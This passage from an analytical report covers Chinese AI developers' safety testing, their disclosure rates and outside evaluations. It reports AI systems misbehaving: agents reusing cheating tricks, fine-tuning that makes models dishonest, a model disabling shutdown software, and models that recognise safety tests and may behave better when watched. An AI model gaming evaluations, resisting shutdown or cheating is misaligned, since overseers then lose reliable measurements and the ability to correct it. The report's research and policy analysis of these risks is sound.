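This weakness matters a great deal in a long attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model has an 80% chance of completing each one. If it cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of completing the attack is:

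0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

If the model can retry each step once, with the same chance of success, its chance per step rises to 96% and its chance of completing the attack rises to about 66%. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows how a fairly small improvement in correcting errors could move a model across a yellow line.

The green result from July 2025 is now too old to rely on. By August 2026, GLM-5.3 could build working attacks for more than half the tasks in ExploitBench, and that month Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold.

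### The February 2026 edition

Liu and colleagues updated five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. They tested 13 models available by the end of January 2026. Eight were Chinese, including two from ByteDance and others from Tencent, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. One of the ByteDance models was Seed1.8, whose model card listed no safety tests in its introduction. The laboratory was therefore testing Seed's models for frontier risks months before Seed announced its alignment department.

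The researchers expanded their test of autonomous cyberattacks to 32 environments. They also found that training a model on data with just 1% to 5% bad examples was enough to make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own business could easily overlook so few bad examples.

The new edition also covers ways to reduce the risks. After one training method, persuasion shifted a model's opinions up to 62.36% less, with no harm to its general abilities. This makes a model harder to manipulate, which is useful when agents negotiate with each other, but not necessarily less able to manipulate people. In another experiment, AI attackers and defenders took turns attacking and repairing a system, which led to more successful repairs.

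Some agents store memories and build tools as they work, and can learn bad behavior from both. For example, an agent that once got a good score by cheating might save the trick and use it again. Simple reminders to behave safely gave these agents only superficial protection. However, agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not appear to become less safe.

Unlike the July report, this edition does not assign zones in its summary or overview table. Readers therefore cannot use them to tell whether ByteDance's models crossed a yellow line or to compare the two editions' headline results directly.

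### Studies of loss of control

A different Shanghai group has concentrated on loss of control. Thorbecke reports that this safety lab, which is linked to Fudan University, tested five prominent open-weight models and concluded that the building blocks of loss of control were already present and measurable. Thorbecke does not name the lab or the models, or explain the tests, so the finding is little help in judging how close any model is to escaping control. The building blocks could be abilities that ordinary office agents need, such as making a long plan or copying files to another computer.

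*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* tries to separate dangerous behaviour from general ability by testing 13 models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The 13 include Alibaba models from 14 billion to 397 billion parameters, used to see whether warning signs increase with size. The smallest, Qwen3-14B, was a baseline expected to be too weak to show many signs. If it had scored as badly as the strongest models, the tests would probably have been measuring something else, such as confusion about the instructions. But Qwen3-14B also belongs to an older generation, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of size from that of newer training.

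The wider evidence is still weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that current models may have some of the relevant properties, but that stronger and more consistent evidence is needed. It attributes the weak evidence to immature tests and warns against concluding that the risk is low.

One reason the tests are immature is that models can recognise them. *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives figures from Fangcun AI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. In tests with an obvious conflict between safety and the task, the model showed awareness of being evaluated in 77% to 95% of cases. When Fangcun disguised the tests as ordinary engineering or research work, the figure fell to between 25% and 67%. Private tests usually aroused much less suspicion than widely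 used public ones, possibly because public questions had leaked into the training data. Shanghai AI Laboratory's capture-the-flag challenges come from a public benchmark, so they may have the same problem.

### Whether companies use the framework

DeepSeek has come closest to adopting the laboratory's method. Its December policy took its red lines from the framework but replaced the zones with three tiers of its own. A model in the laboratory's yellow zone for cyberattacks could still fall into DeepSeek's lowest tier if someone else had already released a more dangerous model.

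新智元 reports that Zhipu and Concordia AI published a related risk framework for open-weight models in September 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia and three from Zhipu. This is the closest Zhipu has come to the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but it was published 19 months after the deadline and too late to guide the release of GLM-5.3. Zhipu does not appear to have committed to following it.

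Companies seem to be getting the method mainly from Concordia, which has worked directly with Zhipu and DeepSeek, and less from the state-backed laboratory.

ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot appear only to have had their models tested. The laboratory can do this without a developer's help, by downloading a model or paying to use it. None of the four companies is known to have changed a release because of the results, and the laboratory has no evident power to make them do so. MERICS credits the laboratory with leading work on China's technical standards for large language models, which could give it more influence. If its tests became part of a standard that regulators enforced, companies would have to respond to a yellow-zone result.

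## How often Chinese developers publish safety results

Chinese developers seldom publish safety results for the models they release. For its October 2026 report *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 by nine companies: ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun. It found a published safety result for 31 of the releases.

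According to SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian news site's account of the study, SemiAnalysis accepted only specific findings on harmful answers, jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not accept a company's general assurance that it tests its models. The findings also had to be about an identifiable version of a model, so a good jailbreak score for one version did not count for its successor.

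| What the developer disclosed | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Result, timing unclear | 6 | 0.7% |
| Claims about safety without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| Mention only in press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

The median delay among late results was 42 days, and the longest delay was 349 days. Zhipu announced GLM-5.2's successor only 53 days after the model's release, so a result published with the median delay would have appeared 11 days before that announcement.

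Few of the results concerned frontier risks. Of the nine documents available at launch over nearly six years, four covered a model's behaviour and three covered its cyber or biological capabilities. That count of three is more relevant to ByteDance's new department than the overall figure of 3.6%, which includes tests of privacy and ordinary refusals. SecurityLab reports that GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of dangerous capabilities.

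Developers published safety results for 7% of reasoning models, about twice the 3.6% rate for all 857 releases. SecurityLab nonetheless describes reasoning models as the most noticeable gap, because 93% of them had no published result. Most reasoning models date from late 2024 or after, so disclosure may have improved a little. A total that starts in 2021 hides any such improvement because it counts an early, weak language model the same as a recent agent.

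### Rates by developer

The three largest companies in the study account for more than half of the releases but less than a third of the results.

| Developer | Releases | With a published result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 238 | 7 | 2.9% |
| Tencent | 133 | 1 | 0.8% |
| ByteDance | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |
| Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Zhipu combined | 366 | 21 | 5.7% |
| All nine | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

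SemiAnalysis warns against ranking developers by these rates. The differences between the three companies rest on a handful of documents. ByteDance's rate is about twice Tencent's, and Alibaba's is the highest, but one more result would have raised Tencent's rate from 0.8% to 1.5%, almost level with ByteDance's.

The way SemiAnalysis counted releases matters even more, because it treated every size of a model, and every dated snapshot, as a separate release. A developer that releases a model in eight sizes, but tests only the largest and publishes the result, would have a rate of 12.5%. A developer that does the same amount of safety work on a model released in one size would have a rate of 100%.

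Counting families of models would avoid this problem, but it could raise or lower a developer's rate. Suppose Alibaba's 238 releases belonged to 40 families. If its seven results came from seven different families, its rate would rise from 2.9% to 17.5%. If all seven were for different sizes of one model, it would fall to 2.5%.

Whether the smaller versions need their own tests depends on the risk. A small model is unlikely to be more help with a biological weapon than the large one it came from, so a developer could reasonably test only the large one. Refusals need testing in each version because they depend on that version's training, and a small model may be easier to trick. New snapshots also need testing, as GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability showed.

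None of this improves the overall picture much. Even if the 857 releases came from only 200 families and every result belonged to a different family, 84.5% of families would have no published result. The count is good evidence that publication was rare, but it can't reliably show which company was most careful.

Little is known about who does the safety work at Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun, the three companies in the count that have received less attention than ByteDance's other rivals. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, and MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, signed the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024, which included a commitment on safety teams. StepFun, another Shanghai start-up, was not among the first signatories. None of the three appears to have announced a separate unit for frontier risk or said who could hold back a model's release.

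### Tests that companies keep private

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of Reuters' report on the study, notes that companies may have tested their models privately. They certainly did some private testing, because Chinese law requires them to test public chatbots before registration.

Chinese developers do a large amount of safety testing that they don't publish. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* counts more than 6,000 filings with the internet regulator, including 67 products and algorithms from Alibaba and three from DeepSeek. A company has to submit a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. According to a Wall Street Journal report that ChinaTalk cites, the company may also have to ask the model between 20,000 and 70,000 questions, far more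 than the official minimum of 2,000 for the main question bank.

Many of the 813 models that Chinese developers released must therefore have gone through the registration tests, which produce the kind of refusal figures that SemiAnalysis was looking for. Developers could publish some of these figures with almost no extra work. But the tests mostly cover content, not frontier risks.

There is little evidence that Chinese developers privately test for frontier risks. The main example is DeepSeek's reported evaluations, known only from anonymous sources. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests for these risks internally at less than one in five. This is one person's guess, and it doesn't rule out simpler tests. The post also makes the fair point that secrecy would be a problem even if the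 tests were excellent.

A company may have decent reasons for saying little about its safety results. Details of which biological questions a model answers well could help people who want to do harm, and a bad score could attract regulators' attention. However, a developer can publish a score without the questions, as Moonshot did with its hacking test. A hospital or bank that wants to use a model can't consider results it hasn't seen, so unpublished tests do little to help customers.

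SemiAnalysis concluded more broadly that safety policy in China restrains services already in use more than it restrains the development and release of frontier models. SecurityLab connects this with the government's plan to spread AI quickly, which aims for new smart devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. SemiAnalysis's conclusion is plausible, and the lack of any mandatory threshold for dangerous capabilities supports it. The publication count supports it less directly, since a company could test a model carefully and delay its release without telling anyone.

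### What changed after 15 September

The study ended just before several of the most substantial disclosures by Chinese developers. Moonshot published hacking scores for two versions of K3.1 Pro in October, and Tencent published its Hy4 system card in November. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro came five days later.

The V4 Pro assessment would add a late result, with a delay of 104 days, because it concerns a model from 13 August, which falls inside the study period. Tencent published Hy4's card with the model's weights, but 16 days after customers could first use the model. Hy4 therefore had a result "at launch" only if the release of the weights counts as the launch.

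The new documents would barely change the overall rate, which would rise from 3.6% to 4.2% if SemiAnalysis added five more releases and found results for all of them. But the nine companies published only three launch documents on cyber or biological capabilities during the study period, so even a few new ones are a real change in practice. A count limited to each company's strongest model since September would show this change much better than the total.

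The change was also uneven. Neither Alibaba's launch of Qwen4-Max nor ByteDance's new department appears to have added any published safety results.

Tencent's evaluators may also be easier to identify than the first news reports suggested. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post from the day after Tencent published the card, links to a notice by Tencent's Hunyuan team when mentioning work by "Fangcun and others". Fangcun AI is the Beijing group that found DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash disabling shutdown software. If it was one of Hy4's evaluators, Tencent chose a tester that had recently published unflattering results about a competitor.

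### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) measures much more than the publication of safety results. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, issues the index twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, three of them Chinese: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It does not grade ByteDance, Tencent or Moonshot, so it does not show how ByteDance compares with its rivals.

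According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using mostly public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures. The institute also sent each company a survey.

The Future of Life Institute converts the grades into numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. DeepSeek got an F, as did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. Alibaba and Zhipu ranked between the top three and the three companies that got an F.

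DeepSeek's position had worsened since the previous edition, in December 2025. The Independent reported then that the Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades, with Alibaba just behind DeepSeek. By July 2026, Alibaba had overtaken DeepSeek, and two Western companies had joined DeepSeek at the bottom.

Disclosure may explain part of the result. Five companies, including Zhipu, answered the survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not, and three of those four got the only Fs. Companies with weak safety practices may see little point in answering questions about them. Reviewers may also have given low marks for work they could not see, because they had only public documents for the companies that did not answer.

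A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing therefore does badly on both the index and SemiAnalysis's count, so the two are not independent evidence of the same thing. The index has the advantage that experts judge the quality of what a company discloses, whereas SemiAnalysis counts a single refusal score and a long report on biological risks as one result each. But eWeek cautions that the index's grades do not certify how safely individual models perform.

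The reviewers found that the industry was weakest in existential safety, which covers preparation for the most extreme risks. This category is the closest to the work ByteDance has assigned to its new department. The July grades are too old to reflect GLM-5.3's delayed release, Tencent's card or DeepSeek's policy, so the next edition will be a better guide to where the Chinese companies now stand.

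### Testing without the developer's help

Outsiders can get around the disclosure problem by testing the models themselves, as Concordia AI does on its monitoring platform. It found, for example, that safety against loss of control stalled in early 2026. If every Chinese developer published a full report, SemiAnalysis's rate would rise sharply and the index grades would probably improve, but Concordia's results would change only if the models did. This makes the monitoring more useful than the other two sources for judging whether Chinese models are dangerous. It is less useful for judging a company's safety team, because a model may get a good safety score on a biology test simply because it is bad at biology.

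CAISI, the American government's testing institute, has also published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy site, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, while comparable American models refused nearly all. Its writer sees Chinese models as a threat to American security, and CAISI belongs to a government competing with China. But anyone can repeat such a test with the published weights, so it is difficult to dismiss as politics.

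Outside testers also have limits, since they usually see a model only after its release and may not know what safeguards the developer considered.

### Models that recognise a test

In June 2026 Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory that evaluates AI safety, reported that Chinese models had become much better at recognising when someone was testing them. The laboratory's founders, Clement Neo and Miro Pluckebaum, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (Chow 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). They used a test developed by Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where somebody threatens its goals or its continued operation.

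Such tests usually check whether the model does something harmful. Neo and Pluckebaum also checked whether it identified the situation as invented. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so in 60% of test instances, according to *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, the notice for a talk by Neo. The news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives figures of 39% for Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier.

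American models have the same problem. Chow notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%. The rise among Chinese models seems to be a side effect of their growing general ability, and Neo Research attributes DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning rather than better alignment. Developers therefore cannot expect the problem to go away as their models improve.

These percentages measure only how often models recognise a test. News reports went somewhat further, and Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, writes that the models also adjust their behaviour. But a model can notice that a story is fictional and still act as it otherwise would have. To show that recognition changes behaviour, researchers would have to compare how often the same model misbehaves when it notices the test and when it doesn't.

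If behaviour does change, the effect on a published score can be large. Take the worst case, in which a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and never mistakes real use for one. If *r* is the share of tests it recognises, then:

measured failure rate = (1 − *r*) × real failure rate

If a model fails in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, then recognising 60% of tests would lower its measured failure rate to 4%. Recognising 80% would lower it to 2%, and a reader who didn't know about the recognition would think the model five times safer than it is.

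The error can also go in the opposite direction, which was a concern in V4 Pro's shutdown tests. A high recognition rate therefore makes a score less certain, but readers can't infer from it whether the score is too high or too low.

A second study found similar behaviour in a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, in tests unrelated to safety. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* examined 2,544 records of K3 at work and found that it referred to the evaluation in about 61% of them, compared with 28% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. K3 spent much of its effort guessing what the test's author wanted, and sometimes mentioned a "grader" that did not exist.

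The 61% is not comparable with Neo Research's 60%, because the tasks and the definition of recognition were different. But LatchBio's finding suggests one way a safety score could mislead without any intention to deceive. A model that has learned to look for the answer a grader wants will often give a safe answer in a safety test, where the wanted answer is plainly the safe one. It may be less careful when a customer asks it to finish a job quickly and nobody seems to be grading the result.

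This affects developers' own tests as much as anyone else's. Neo told Chow that a developer's results might not reflect how its model behaves after release, and called this "a really big problem". A department like ByteDance's could test a model carefully, report good scores to the head of the lab and still be wrong about how the model will behave in Doubao.

Testers can partly address this by disguising a test as routine work, as Fangcun did with V4.1 Flash. They can also search the model's written reasoning for references to a possible test and report those runs separately. That search misses any suspicion that does not appear in the written reasoning, so published recognition rates may be too low.

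SemiAnalysis counts a safety result the same whether or not the developer checked if the model recognised that it was being tested. That was reasonable for most of the study period, when Chinese models rarely noticed tests, but it is a poor standard for agents released in late 2026. A useful system card would now report, next to each safety score, how often the model suspected a test and how much its behaviour changed when it did.
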